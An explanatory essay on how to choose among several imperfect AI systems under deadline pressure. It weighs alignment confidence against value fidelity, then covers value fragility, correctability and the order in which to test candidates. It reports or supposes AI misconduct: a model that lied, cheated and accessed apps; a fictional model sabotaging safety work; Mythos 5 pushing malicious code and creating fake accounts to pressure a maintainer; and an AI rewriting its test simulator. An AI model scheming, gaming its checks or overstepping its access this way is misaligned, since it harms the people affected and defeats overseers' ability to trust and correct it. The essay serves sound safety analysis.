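# Choosing among several imperfect AI systems under deadline pressure

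## The decision and what goes into it

Organisations that build or govern AI sometimes have to choose by a deadline among several systems that could do the same job. The choice is hard when no system is known to be safe and delay is also harmful, for instance because a competitor will act first. Work in decision theory, economics and AI safety addresses how to compare the systems, how much to test them, how long to wait, and how much authority to give the chosen one.

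One of the smaller decisions of this kind is a company's choice of which model to sell. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it missed the company's safety bar (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model had looked set to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, which was already released (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

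At the other end, a laboratory or a government decides which AI to trust to build the next generation. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, calls this deferring. The AIs do almost all the work of developing more capable successors, manage outside dangers such as rival projects, and make the strategic decisions.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in the form of a story, describes a choice at this level in detail. A fictional American company has just built Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company's monitors find that copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research when random noise disturbs their workings, almost as though they had been spending effort on sabotage. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4, bring back the weaker Agent-3, and have it design a successor that people can understand and trust.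 A joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Returning to Agent-3 is also risky, because it too lacks the values its makers intended, though it has no hostile plan.

### The terms

A *candidate* is any system the decision maker could choose. *Alignment confidence* is the probability that a candidate really pursues the aims its makers intended and will not turn against them. It depends on who is judging as well as on the evidence, so two people who read the same test results can have different confidence in the same candidate. It also requires a yes-or-no definition of alignment, even though alignment comes in degrees. Agent-3, for example, is honest only about things its training could check, but it is not scheming to take over. Anyone estimating the probability that it is aligned would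 first have to decide whether that counts as aligned.

*Value fidelity* is how good the outcome would be if the candidate pursues its intended aims, on a scale from 0 (catastrophe) to 100 (the best achievable). Decision theorists usually define the points in between by comparison with a gamble. An outcome scores 60 if the decision maker would be equally willing to accept it for certain or take a 60 percent chance of the best achievable outcome and a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

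A candidate can score low because it lacks ability or because its aims are flawed. Even a perfectly obedient system does limited good if it cannot cure diseases or fend off attacks. On aims, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation, argues for handing over to AIs that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when those conclusions are far from current practice. It warns that other AIs would lock in the moral beliefs of people alive now. Such an AI might do exactly what its makers wanted, so its alignment confidence could be close to 1, but its fidelity would still be poor if its makers were badly wrong about something that matters.

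The *fallback* is what happens if the decision maker hasn't chosen a candidate by the deadline. Often a rival then deploys its own system, and how bad that is depends on how careful the rival has been.

Some deadlines have no fixed date, only a *hazard*, which is the chance per unit of time that waiting ends badly, through a rival's move or another disaster. A hazard of 5 percent a month compounds to about 46 percent over a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds his account of timing on this accumulating risk in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares launching a superintelligence (an AI far more able than any human) to risky surgery for severe heart disease. The untreated patient probably survives any given day, while the operation could kill at once. A more skilful surgeon may become available later, if the patient lives that long.

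A choice is *irreversible* to the extent that the decision maker cannot undo it later without unacceptable loss. A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually withdraw it, though it cannot undo the harm the model has already done. Once the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, it cannot get them back. Deferring in Redwood Research's full sense is even harder to reverse, because no remaining safeguard would hold against an AI seeking power for itself. People can also slide into an irreversible position without deciding to. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 already runs the company's cybersecurity and much of its daily business by the time warnings about it reach the safety team. Waiting can be irreversible too, since nobody can go back and choose a candidate after a rival's system has taken over the field.

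### Why the safest candidate may not be the best one

The choice is harder if confidence and fidelity favour different candidates, which may happen because candidates differ in ability. Redwood Research argues that less capable AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to be schemers, meaning systems that feign good behaviour while working towards aims of their own. It advises people who must defer to AIs to choose ones only slightly above the minimum ability the work requires. But the work includes handling outside dangers before they cause harm, and a more capable AI may do that better. Redwood accepts that using AIs too capable for people to stay confident in their alignment might sometimes lower the total risk. It also expects the right balance to be hard to estimate, even when the decision is due.

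So extra ability tends to raise fidelity and lower confidence, though a newer system might be better trained and therefore both more capable and safer. Where this tendency holds, each of the simple rules fails if followed strictly. Someone who always picks the safest system could end up with one as limited as a pocket calculator, while someone who always picks the best overlooks the chance that it will turn on its owners.

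The standard way to combine the two considerations is to weight each outcome by its probability:

**expected value = confidence × fidelity + (1 − confidence) × value of catastrophe**

With catastrophe at 0 the second term drops out, and a candidate's value is just its confidence times its fidelity.

Bostrom's simplest model applies the same formula to years of life. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years and that a failed one would kill everyone immediately. If x is the chance of failure, launching now beats never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97 percent. That threshold looks absurdly permissive, largely because of the assumptions put into the formula. The model covers only people who already exist, gives the thousandth year of a life the same weight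 as the next one, and leaves out the option of launching later. Bostrom relaxes the last two assumptions later in the paper and leaves future generations for other work.

### A running example

Suppose a laboratory has three candidate systems. A is older and well understood, C is the newest and most capable, and B is in between. If the laboratory doesn't pick one in time, a rival deploys its own system, and the outcome is worth 30.

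How far the laboratory should trust its candidates depends on how hard alignment is, which the laboratory does not know. If alignment is easy, ordinary training mostly gives AI systems the aims their makers intended. If it is hard, ordinary training often fails to do so, especially in the most capable systems. The example gives each possibility a probability of one half. All its figures are invented for illustration and are not estimates about any real system.

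| | Confidence if alignment is easy | Confidence if alignment is hard | Fidelity | Value if easy | Value if hard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 60 | 57 | 48 | 52.5 |
| Candidate B | 0.90 | 0.55 | 80 | 72 | 44 | 58 |
| Candidate C | 0.90 | 0.30 | 95 | 85.5 | 28.5 | 57 |
| Fallback (rival's system) | – | – | – | 30 | 30 | 30 |

B's row is 0.90 × 80 = 72 for the easy state, 0.55 × 80 = 44 for the hard state, and 58 for the average of the two.

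"Pick the safest" selects A, which has the highest confidence in both states. "Pick the best" selects C, which has the highest fidelity. The formula selects B, even though C would do better if alignment is easy and A would do better if it is hard. B has the highest average because it is close to the best candidate in both states. It leads C by only one point, so a small change in the odds would put C ahead. The odds are also the least realistic part of the example. In practice, the parties often cannot agree on any odds, a situation that decision theorists call deep uncertainty.

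If alignment is hard, C is worth 28.5, which is less than the 30 from letting the rival go ahead, though C's average doesn't show this. A laboratory that knew alignment was hard should therefore prefer losing the race to winning it with C.

Averaged over the two states, the chance of catastrophe is 12.5 percent with A, 27.5 percent with B and 40 percent with C. Under the formula, a gain of 5.5 points of expected value justifies moving from A to B, even though the move more than doubles the chance of catastrophe. Many people would refuse that trade, and they would not necessarily be making an arithmetic mistake. A fidelity of 60 for A means being indifferent between A's intended outcome and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Someone who would never take that gamble should have given A a higher score.

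The two states also make the candidates' risks correlated, because whatever makes alignment hard for C makes it harder for A and B as well. Bad news about C makes the hard state more likely, so it should lower the laboratory's opinion of A somewhat.

### Choosing a system and choosing a time

The laboratory has to decide which candidate to use and when to stop deliberating. Most of the relevant theory addresses one of these questions and holds the other fixed.

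The theory of choice under uncertainty handles several options at once, as the table requires, but in its basic form the options don't change while the decision maker thinks. Economists who study irreversible investment account for time. They typically study a firm deciding when to put money into one project that it cannot undo, when waiting would bring better information. Bostrom's timing models similarly concern when to launch one superintelligence, given a risk of failure that falls as safety work continues. Theorists of delegation study when and how far to rely on a single AI whose alignment is uncertain, as in *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) and *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025).

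Models of technology races add a rival to the decision and usually reduce the developer's options to going fast or going slow. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that frames AI safety risks as problems in game theory, includes a typical example. A developer's closest competitor is weeks away from releasing a similar system. Each firm can delay to finish its alignment work or rush out a system with known gaps. A firm does best if it rushes while the other delays, and worst if it delays while the other rushes. Each firm gains by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush, even though both would do better if both delayed. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma. But the game gives each firm only one system. It leaves out the option of shipping an older, better-understood model on time, which might let a developer avoid the dilemma.

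In the running example, a rule for a single system lets the laboratory check whether each candidate beats the fallback. A needs a confidence of 0.50 to match the rival's 30 points, B needs 0.375 and C about 0.32. Their average confidences are 0.875, 0.725 and 0.60. All three pass comfortably, so the laboratory still does not know which one to use. A rule for a single moment lets it rank them, but does not determine when to stop refining the ranking. If a committee argues over B's 58 points and C's 57 until the deadline passes, it ends up with 30.

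The two questions also interact, because the list of candidates can change before the deadline. In *AI 2027*, the safety team proposes going back from Agent-4 to Agent-3 in order to build a better successor, which is both a choice of system and a decision to wait. To include that proposal in the table, the laboratory would need a row for a system that does not exist yet. The confidence and fidelity in that row would depend on how much of its two-month lead the laboratory was willing to spend building the system.

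## Weighing confidence in alignment against closeness of values

In the running example, candidate B leads candidate C by 58 points to 57. With catastrophe scored at 0, C would match B if confidence in its alignment rose from 60 percent to about 61 percent (58 ÷ 95). If the laboratory instead keeps the confidence at 60 percent and raises C's fidelity from 95 to 97, C scores 0.60 × 97 = 58.2 and moves ahead.

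Nobody can judge the value of a future to within two points in a hundred, or tell a 60 percent chance of alignment from a 61 percent one, so the laboratory should treat B and C as tied. A's third place is a little more secure, because its fidelity is 60 and would have to be 66.3 to match B.

The comparison comes down to two ratios:

**C beats B when (fidelity of C ÷ fidelity of B) is greater than (confidence in B ÷ confidence in C)**

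Here the first ratio is 95 ÷ 80 = 1.19 and the second is 0.725 ÷ 0.60 = 1.21. The formula also shows where further work would help most. One more percentage point of confidence adds 0.95 points to C and 0.60 to A, while one more point of fidelity adds about 0.88 to A and 0.60 to C. If these improvements take similar resources, safety work does more good on C, and work on the quality of the outcome does more good on A.

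### When catastrophe is worse than extinction

The table gives every catastrophe the value 0, although some would be much worse than others. Using negative values for the worse ones requires redefining 0. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, sets 0 at extinction, meaning that humans die out and no morally valuable successor replaces them, so any outcome worse than that has a negative value. The top of the scale is roughly the best future that humanity could feasibly reach.

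If the three candidates keep their fidelities on this scale and a catastrophe has value *v*, then A is worth 52.5 + 0.125*v*, B is worth 58 + 0.275*v*, and C is worth 57 + 0.40*v*.

| Value of catastrophe | A | B | C | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 55 | 63.5 | 65 | C |
| 0 | 52.5 | 58 | 57 | B |
| −20 | 50 | 52.5 | 49 | B |
| −50 | 46.3 | 44.3 | 37 | A |
| −100 | 40 | 30.5 | 17 | A |

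When *v*, the value of a catastrophe, is 0, B scores 5.5 points higher than A. B also carries 15 percentage points more risk of catastrophe, so A overtakes it when *v* drops below −5.5 ÷ 0.15, or about −37. C overtakes B when *v* is above 8. It could be that high, for instance, because a misaligned system might take control and still leave people reasonably well off.

Someone who assigns the catastrophe a value of −37 would be indifferent between certain extinction and a gamble with a 27 percent chance of the best future and a 73 percent chance of the catastrophe. Anyone who would want better odds before taking that gamble should prefer A to B.

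The fallback's value may also depend on *v*. If its 30 points represent an even chance of catastrophe and of an outcome worth 60, a rival's system is worth 30 + 0.5*v*, which is less than any of the three candidates for every negative *v*. Fear of a terrible catastrophe is then a reason to pick A but not to stand aside. But if the rival is careful and the 30 points represent a safe, mediocre result, standing aside beats C once *v* falls below about −68 and B once it falls below about −102.

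The usual reason for a value this low is suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that digital beings may one day greatly outnumber biological ones, and a society that owns such beings like software could treat them very badly. They also find it implausible that there is a limit to how bad a world can be. If there were, adding any amount of suffering to a world already near that limit would make almost no difference, so a small benefit could justify it. Without a limit, *v* could be far below −37.

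One reply is that *v* is an average over everything a misaligned system might do, and most of those outcomes may be plain extinction. This counts against A only if the terrible cases are very rare. If one failure in twenty is worth −1,000 and the rest are worth 0, the average is −50 and A wins. If only one in a thousand is terrible, it would have to be worth less than about −37,000 for A to win. People who reject A on these grounds are relying on an estimate of how often failures go that badly, and nobody has good evidence for such an estimate.

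### Near misses

According to the "near miss" argument, some candidates' failures would be worse than others, though the analysis so far has treated them as equally bad. A system whose aims have nothing to do with people might kill everyone for raw materials, but it would have no interest in creating minds that suffer. A system that has learned most human values cares about minds and might fill the world with them. If it is wrong about one thing, such as which experiences are pleasant, the result could be worse than extinction.

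Two formal papers give the argument some support. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare an agent that pursues an arbitrary goal with one that pursues the exact reverse of what its designer wants. They expect the reversed goal to do far worse in typical cases, because the agent aims at bad outcomes instead of reaching them by accident.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a goal can be right almost everywhere and still lead to the worst outcome. In the simplest case, an AI sets two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. The AI agrees exactly on the first three settings but values the crash at 1.0, so it crashes the trains. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and one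 error among them would be enough. Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for worlds that vary continuously. However strict the limit on how often and how far the AI's values may differ from people's, some set of values stays within it and still ranks the worst possible state highest.

In the running example, near misses would hurt B more than a general fall in *v* does. If A's failures are worth 0, B loses its lead when its own failures are worth only −20, since 0.275 × 20 = 5.5.

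The result is weaker than it sounds because it shows only what is possible. Cross and colleagues point out that the values they construct for the continuous case are unnatural, and they expect most natural sets of values that pass a strict check to be well aligned. Estimating how likely a near miss is would require knowing which values training tends to produce, which they leave open. The kind of error also affects how easily testers can catch it. A system with entirely backwards values would behave badly on ordinary tasks, so testers should catch it easily. The railway error is harder to catch because the AI behaves well in every setting but one.

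The argument gives the laboratory a reason to ask how each candidate would fail, and to enter a separate value of catastrophe for each. It does not favour training systems less well, because closer values make failure less likely, and a laboratory that gave them up would lose many good outcomes to make a few bad ones milder.

### Whether small errors cost little or nearly everything

Assigning fidelities of 60, 80 and 95 assumes that a system with somewhat flawed aims still delivers most of what people want. *Value is Fragile* (2009), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, is the best-known argument against that assumption. Yudkowsky describes a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds the best experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind values the feeling of discovery without caring whether it discovers anything. A third makes real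 discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky argues that the loss of one component in each case removes almost everything of worth.

Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent system would not notice the mistake, because it would have no standard by which to count it as one. Human boredom evolved, and most possible minds would explore only while exploring was useful, then repeat the best thing they had found. He does allow that some components could be missing without ruining everything.

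Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned the idea into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but a robot's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot can always do slightly better on its goal by taking resources from an attribute that the goal leaves out. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level.

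One of their examples is a system that recommends articles and videos. Its designer cares equally about four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Each has a score, and the squares of the four scores cannot add up to more than 100. An even split gives each a score of 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement pushes both to about 7, and if the other two drop to zero, the total is about 14.

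The full theorem is more drastic, because in it the loss has no limit. It depends on several assumptions:

- More of every attribute is better, and costs resources.
- If the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do great damage.
- The robot pursues the same goal for ever and gets as far with it as anything could.

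Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, criticises the middle two assumptions. Suppose people care about happiness and beauty, a machine maximises only happiness, and beauty cannot fall below zero. If the world starts with 2 units of each, the total rises from 4 to about 4.25. If it starts with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to the same 4.25. So maximising an incomplete goal can help people who start out badly off. Neth also shows that the second assumption rules out any measure of value with a lower limit, although an incomplete goal can plainly do harm even when such a limit exists.

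Neth then proposes a weaker condition that doesn't require unlimited losses. A machine eventually leaves people worse off than today if its goal omits something so important that any world with the least possible amount of it is worse than the present one. This is easier to believe than the original theorem, and it is still bad news for anyone choosing an AI. But it covers only where the process ends, not how soon the harm starts.

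A complete list of attributes would not remove the problem. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both how many meals it serves and how satisfied customers are. If it weighs the two wrongly, it may serve as many meals as it can and let satisfaction fall to nothing. How bad the result is depends on which combinations of meals and satisfaction are possible. The only guarantee is that neither could be increased without reducing the other.

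### How narrow the target is

Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a similar worry from moral philosophy. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people with no war, little suffering and a restored natural world. They argue that even this could fall far short of the best feasible future, because it might be far too small or rest on a wrong view of what makes a life good.

They suggest treating the value of a future as the product of several factors, so one low factor makes the value low even if the others are high. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03.

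They call a moral view *fussy* if it counts few futures as close to the best, and *easygoing* if it counts many. In their analysis, most plausible views are fussy. If value grows in proportion to resources, for example, a perfect civilisation that fills only our galaxy achieves one part in 20 billion of the value possible. Putting an upper limit on value avoids that result, but on many such views even a tiny proportion of suffering is ruinous. In a companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they ask whether people would deliberately aim for one of these few good futures. They see some hope in bargains between people with different values, but warn that threats could cancel the gains.

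However, the multiplication is a toy model, and people who mainly want others to live as they choose can reasonably call the common-sense utopia close to ideal. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* also warns against assuming that a future worth a hundred-thousandth as much as the best one would be barren. Our own world with all the pain removed might score no higher.

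Small errors in alignment are also not enough to show that disaster will follow. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) grants that artificial agents will probably be misaligned in the weak sense that their goals do not fully match their designers'. But it argues that concluding that AI will strip humanity of power requires misalignment in a much stronger sense.

The harm an imperfect goal can do depends heavily on how capable the system pursuing it is. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid and scores well when there are few outages and the code passes simulated tests. A weak system that acts at random can hardly get a change accepted. A very strong one loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass, and risks a huge blackout. Under their assumptions, virtually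 any fixed goal that scores only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. But they also prove that if capability is limited enough, an AI whose goal is built from very little information about people's wishes can still be better than no AI.

Their theorem probably overstates how much a designer would have to specify. It assumes that the values of different outcomes, or of different groups of similar outcomes, are independent, so the agent learns nothing about one group from another. Human values are more patterned than that, and someone who knows that people hate hospitals losing electricity can guess how they feel about losing clean water.

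Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. More precisely, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that whether optimising an imperfect measure harder helps or hurts depends on which is more prone to extremes, the true goal or the error in the measure. If the goal is, the highest scores mostly come from good outcomes, and more optimisation helps. If the errors are much more prone to extremes, the highest scores mostly come from mistakes, and more optimisation can make outcomes worse. Nobody knows which case applies to a superintelligence trained on human judgements.

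The evidence for fragility is therefore strongest for a very capable system that pursues one fixed goal without limit. Fidelities like those in the table are reasonable for a system that people supervise and use for bounded tasks, but they look optimistic for one that is to take over all important decisions. In that role, C's 95 is the most doubtful because C is the most capable.

The choice among candidates depends partly on whether fragility lowers all the scores together. Dividing every fidelity by a hundred leaves the ranking unchanged if catastrophe is worth 0, but it moves the value of catastrophe at which A overtakes B from −37 to −0.37. So on a fussy view, the safest candidate is the better choice even if catastrophe is only slightly worse than extinction.

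If fidelity falls unevenly, the effect can be the opposite. Suppose B's flaws reduce its fidelity to 5 while C has a fidelity of 50. C is then the better choice whenever confidence in its alignment is above about 7 percent. People who believe that value is fragile can therefore end up supporting either the safest candidate or the riskiest.

### Values that people can still correct

The theorem about incomplete goals assumes that nobody changes the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a version in which a person regularly checks the state of the world and either gives the robot a new goal or turns it off. Each new goal covers the attributes that matter most at that moment. Each step is an improvement as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person intervenes. If the robot also leaves the omitted attributes untouched, and the person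 picks the right pair of attributes to trade off each time, the process ends at the best possible state.

Neth objects that this asks too much of the person, who has to know how much each attribute matters in each situation. People use simplified goals because they cannot measure such things. Neth proposes a more modest method, in which people set the best goal they can, watch whether life in general is getting better or worse, and stop the machine when it gets worse. This doesn't guarantee any gain, but it prevents a long decline. Both methods need a system that lets people change its goal and switch it off.

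For this reason, a candidate with a lower score today can be the better choice. Suppose people can correct A later, while B's values are fixed once the laboratory deploys it. To match B's 58 points, A needs an average fidelity of 66.3. If there is a 20 percent chance of raising A's fidelity from 60 to 95, its average fidelity is 67 and it is worth 58.6 points, slightly more than B.

That figure counts only improvements. The people in charge of A could also make it worse, by mistake or to serve themselves. If there is a 10 percent chance that they bring its fidelity down to 20, the average is 63, A is worth about 55, and B is ahead again. So the laboratory has to judge the people who will correct A as well as A itself. It also has to believe that A will still accept correction after gaining influence, and a scheming system would appear to accept it until then. But such a system would count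 as misaligned, so the confidence of 0.875 already covers that risk.

### Values that change through reflection

People can't correct mistakes they don't recognise. In the Forethought essay *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues instead for systems that revise their own values, on the grounds that AIs could become more virtuous than people, better at hard decisions, and fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change.

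The essay compares three kinds of future. In an optimal world, AIs use resources according to the correct values, if there are any. In a compromise world, they follow a settlement among reasonable moral views. For example, if half of all people would accept a theory after careful thought, that theory gets half the seats in an imaginary parliament. In an unguided world, which Bentham's Bulldog expects if humans stay in control, nobody optimises for any moral view. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of the optimal world, and the unguided world less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world.

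If those guesses are right, even a 1 percent chance of the optimal world is worth more than the certainty of the unguided one. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend such a gamble, and sets strict conditions for handing most decisions to AIs. There should be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. They should be good at philosophy, stable in their preferences, willing to change their minds for good reasons, and far more intelligent than people. They should also have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company.

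One objection is that people would lose their say. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human control may disenfranchise far more beings, if most future minds are digital and have no rights. This reply depends on digital minds having moral standing, which many people doubt. A possible compromise is to use resources near Earth according to human values and distant ones for whatever is most valuable.

A harder problem is telling a moral discovery from a malfunction. Suppose a reflective AI reaches a conclusion that almost everyone finds repugnant. It may have understood something people can't, or its values may have drifted, and the two look alike from outside. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs do better philosophy than the best humans. That would test how well an AI argues, but a scheming AI could argue well too. Yudkowsky points out that any change for the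 better needs a standard of improvement, and an AI has the right standard only if people have managed to give it one. Reflection can therefore correct an AI's mistaken moral opinions only if the AI starts with that standard.

Reflection also complicates the table, because the makers can't check the alignment of a system meant to think for itself by comparing its conclusions with their own. A reflective candidate might deserve a higher fidelity than B but a lower confidence, because it is harder to test. Bentham's Bulldog's own conditions would take a long time to meet, so with a deadline close, the laboratory would do better to choose a system that people can correct, and to let it propose moral revisions without acting on them.

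### Whose values set the scale

All these calculations assume that the people choosing agree on what a good outcome is. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides. A fidelity score of 80 depends on whose standards are used, and the laboratory's staff, its government and people in other countries might all give B different scores.

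An AI that acted exactly as a conscientious person would might still fall short of what people expect of it. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites studies in which people do not always judge an AI and a human by the same standard. Human behaviour is therefore not a neutral standard for an AI to copy, although developers often assume that an AI should do what a person would do in its place.

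*Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) distinguishes three ways for an AI to decide when the people it affects disagree about morality. A *moral solution* applies a moral theory or principle, ideally one that everybody can accept. A *compromise solution* looks for a fair settlement. An *epistemic solution* treats people's opinions as evidence about what is right, like conflicting reports about whether a cinema is open. Robinson argues that the choice among them is best framed as a question of moral risk.

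The people choosing a system have the same options. Suppose half of the laboratory's committee values a catastrophe at 0, and the other half, fearing great suffering, values it at −50. The first half prefers B to A by 58 to 52.5, while the second prefers A to B by 46.3 to 44.3.

With a moral solution, the committee settles on a principle and picks the candidate that follows from it. With a compromise, it might choose B, because the second group would lose only 2 points under B, while the first group would lose 5.5 under A. That comparison assumes that a point means the same to both groups, which may not be true. With an epistemic solution, a committee that trusts the two views equally would value the catastrophe at −25 and again favour B. It would switch to A only if it thought the second group's view was more than about 73 percent likely to be right.

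Some philosophers doubt that a single scale can capture such choices. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang describes options as *on a par* when people can compare them but neither is better and they are not equally good. Careers in medicine and architecture may be on a par, and so may B and C, since one is safer and the other would do more good if it worked. If B and C are on a par, raising C's fidelity from 95 to 97 need not settle the choice, whatever result the formula gives. Chang holds that tossing a coin is acceptable when options are uncertain or impossible to compare, but not when they are on a par. Chang proposes building AI systems that recognise these hard choices and bring in a person to make them.

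## Testing several candidates in limited time

Candidates B and C are too close for the laboratory to separate by refining its estimates, so it needs evidence about how the systems behave. Testing takes staff, computing power and some of the time left before the deadline. The laboratory therefore has to decide what to test first and how much a good result should change its view.

### Which candidate to test first

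Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best order for a simplified version of this problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with a prize of uncertain value, and pays a fee to open a box and see its prize. The searcher can stop at any point and keep the best prize found so far.

Each box has a *reservation value*, z. This is the guaranteed payoff that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box first. It solves the equation

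**cost of the test = E[max(value − z, 0)]**

where E means the average over everything the box might contain. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize beats z, counting a prize below z as zero. The best policy is to open boxes in order of z, highest first, and to stop once the best prize so far is above the z of every closed box.

If a box holds a prize R with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, the equation reduces to z = R − cost ÷ *p*. Suppose system X is worth 100 with probability 0.5 and costs 5 to test, while system Y is worth 70 with probability 0.9 and costs 2. X has a z of 100 − 5 ÷ 0.5 = 90, and Y has a z of 70 − 2 ÷ 0.9 = 67.8. The laboratory should test X first, even though Y is worth more on average (63 versus 50).

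Testing Y first never lets the laboratory skip X's test. Even if Y works and gives the laboratory a system worth 70, the chance of getting one worth 100 still makes X worth testing. If the laboratory starts with X, it finds a system worth 100 half the time and can skip Y's test. Starting with X therefore yields 75.5 on average after costs, compared with 74.5 for starting with Y.

In Weitzman's own example, a company can research two technologies. The first costs 15 to develop and has equal chances of saving the company 100 or 55. The second costs 20 and has a 20 percent chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. The company should start with the second, even though the first is cheaper, less variable and better on average. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) leaves out development time and gives reservation values of 70 for the first and 140 for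 the second.

The severity of the bad outcomes doesn't affect z, because a searcher who finds a bad prize leaves it in the box. This reasoning applies to AI systems only if the test reliably exposes a bad system and does no damage itself. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model with internet access. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

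Weitzman's model can include such accidents. In a footnote, he suggests allowing for a chance that investigating an option causes a catastrophe, which ends the search and wipes out every reward. If that chance is 20 percent for X and zero for Y, the reservation value of X drops from 90 to 58.3 and the laboratory should start with Y. The order changes once X's chance exceeds about 13 percent.

A close deadline can also change the order. Weitzman assumes that the searcher has time to open every box and cannot keep a prize without opening its box. If the laboratory has time for only one test and forbids untested systems, testing Y is worth 0.9 × 70 − 2 = 61, while testing X is worth only 45. If it allows untested systems, it should test X and use Y untested if X fails. This yields 76.5, slightly more than a plan that also tests Y after X fails. The second test would be a waste because, in this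 example, the laboratory has nothing better to use if Y fails too.

When a searcher may take an unopened box, no simple ranking is best in every case. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) shows that the right order for two boxes can depend on what is found in a third. It also shows that the searcher can get at least half the best possible payoff by using the better of two policies: Weitzman's rule, or taking the box with the highest average without opening any. Beyhaghi and Cai report that finding the exact best policy is computationally hard in general, but with three candidates the laboratory can work through every case.

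Weitzman also assumes that the boxes are independent, but in the running example the candidates' risks depend on how hard alignment is. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) adapts the rule by recalculating the reservation values after each result. The table below gives the full calculation for the running example, assuming that the laboratory has time for one test, that the test costs nothing and shows for certain whether a candidate is aligned, and that the candidates' risks are correlated only because they all depend on how hard alignment is.

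| Candidate tested | Chance of a pass | Choice and value after a pass | Choice and value after a failure | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | – | 58 (B) |
| A | 0.875 | A, 60 | B, 49.6 | 58.7 |
| B | 0.725 | B, 80 | A, 49.6 | 71.7 |
| C | 0.60 | C, 95 | A, 49.1 | 76.7 |

Testing A is almost worthless because the laboratory already trusts it. C is the best candidate to test. If C fails, the probability that alignment is hard rises from 50 to 87.5 percent, which weakens the case for B more than the case for A. The laboratory should then choose A instead of B, its first choice before the test.

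### Dividing a fixed number of noisy tests

A single test run can miss a problem, because an AI system can behave well in one run and badly in the next. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs. If every run has the same independent chance of about 21 percent, a tester would miss the problem 79 percent of the time with one run and 31 percent of the time with five. The tester would need 13 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

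Statisticians study how to divide a fixed number of noisy tests under the name of *best-arm identification*, after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines. One standard method is *sequential halving*. Suppose the laboratory has eight versions of a system and time for 240 runs. An even split would give each version 30. Sequential halving divides the runs into three equal rounds:

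1. All eight versions get 10 runs each, and the laboratory drops the four with the lowest scores.
2. The remaining four get 20 runs each, and the laboratory again drops the lower half.
3. The last two get 40 runs each, and the higher score wins.

Each finalist ends up with 70 runs, which makes the margin of error about a third smaller than with 30. But an unlucky first round can eliminate a good version. A version that passes 90 percent of the time has about a 7 percent chance of passing seven or fewer of its first 10 runs.

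The method helps much less with three candidates. With 60 runs, the two finalists get 25 each instead of 20, as they would in an even split. It is more useful earlier, when a developer has dozens of versions to choose from.

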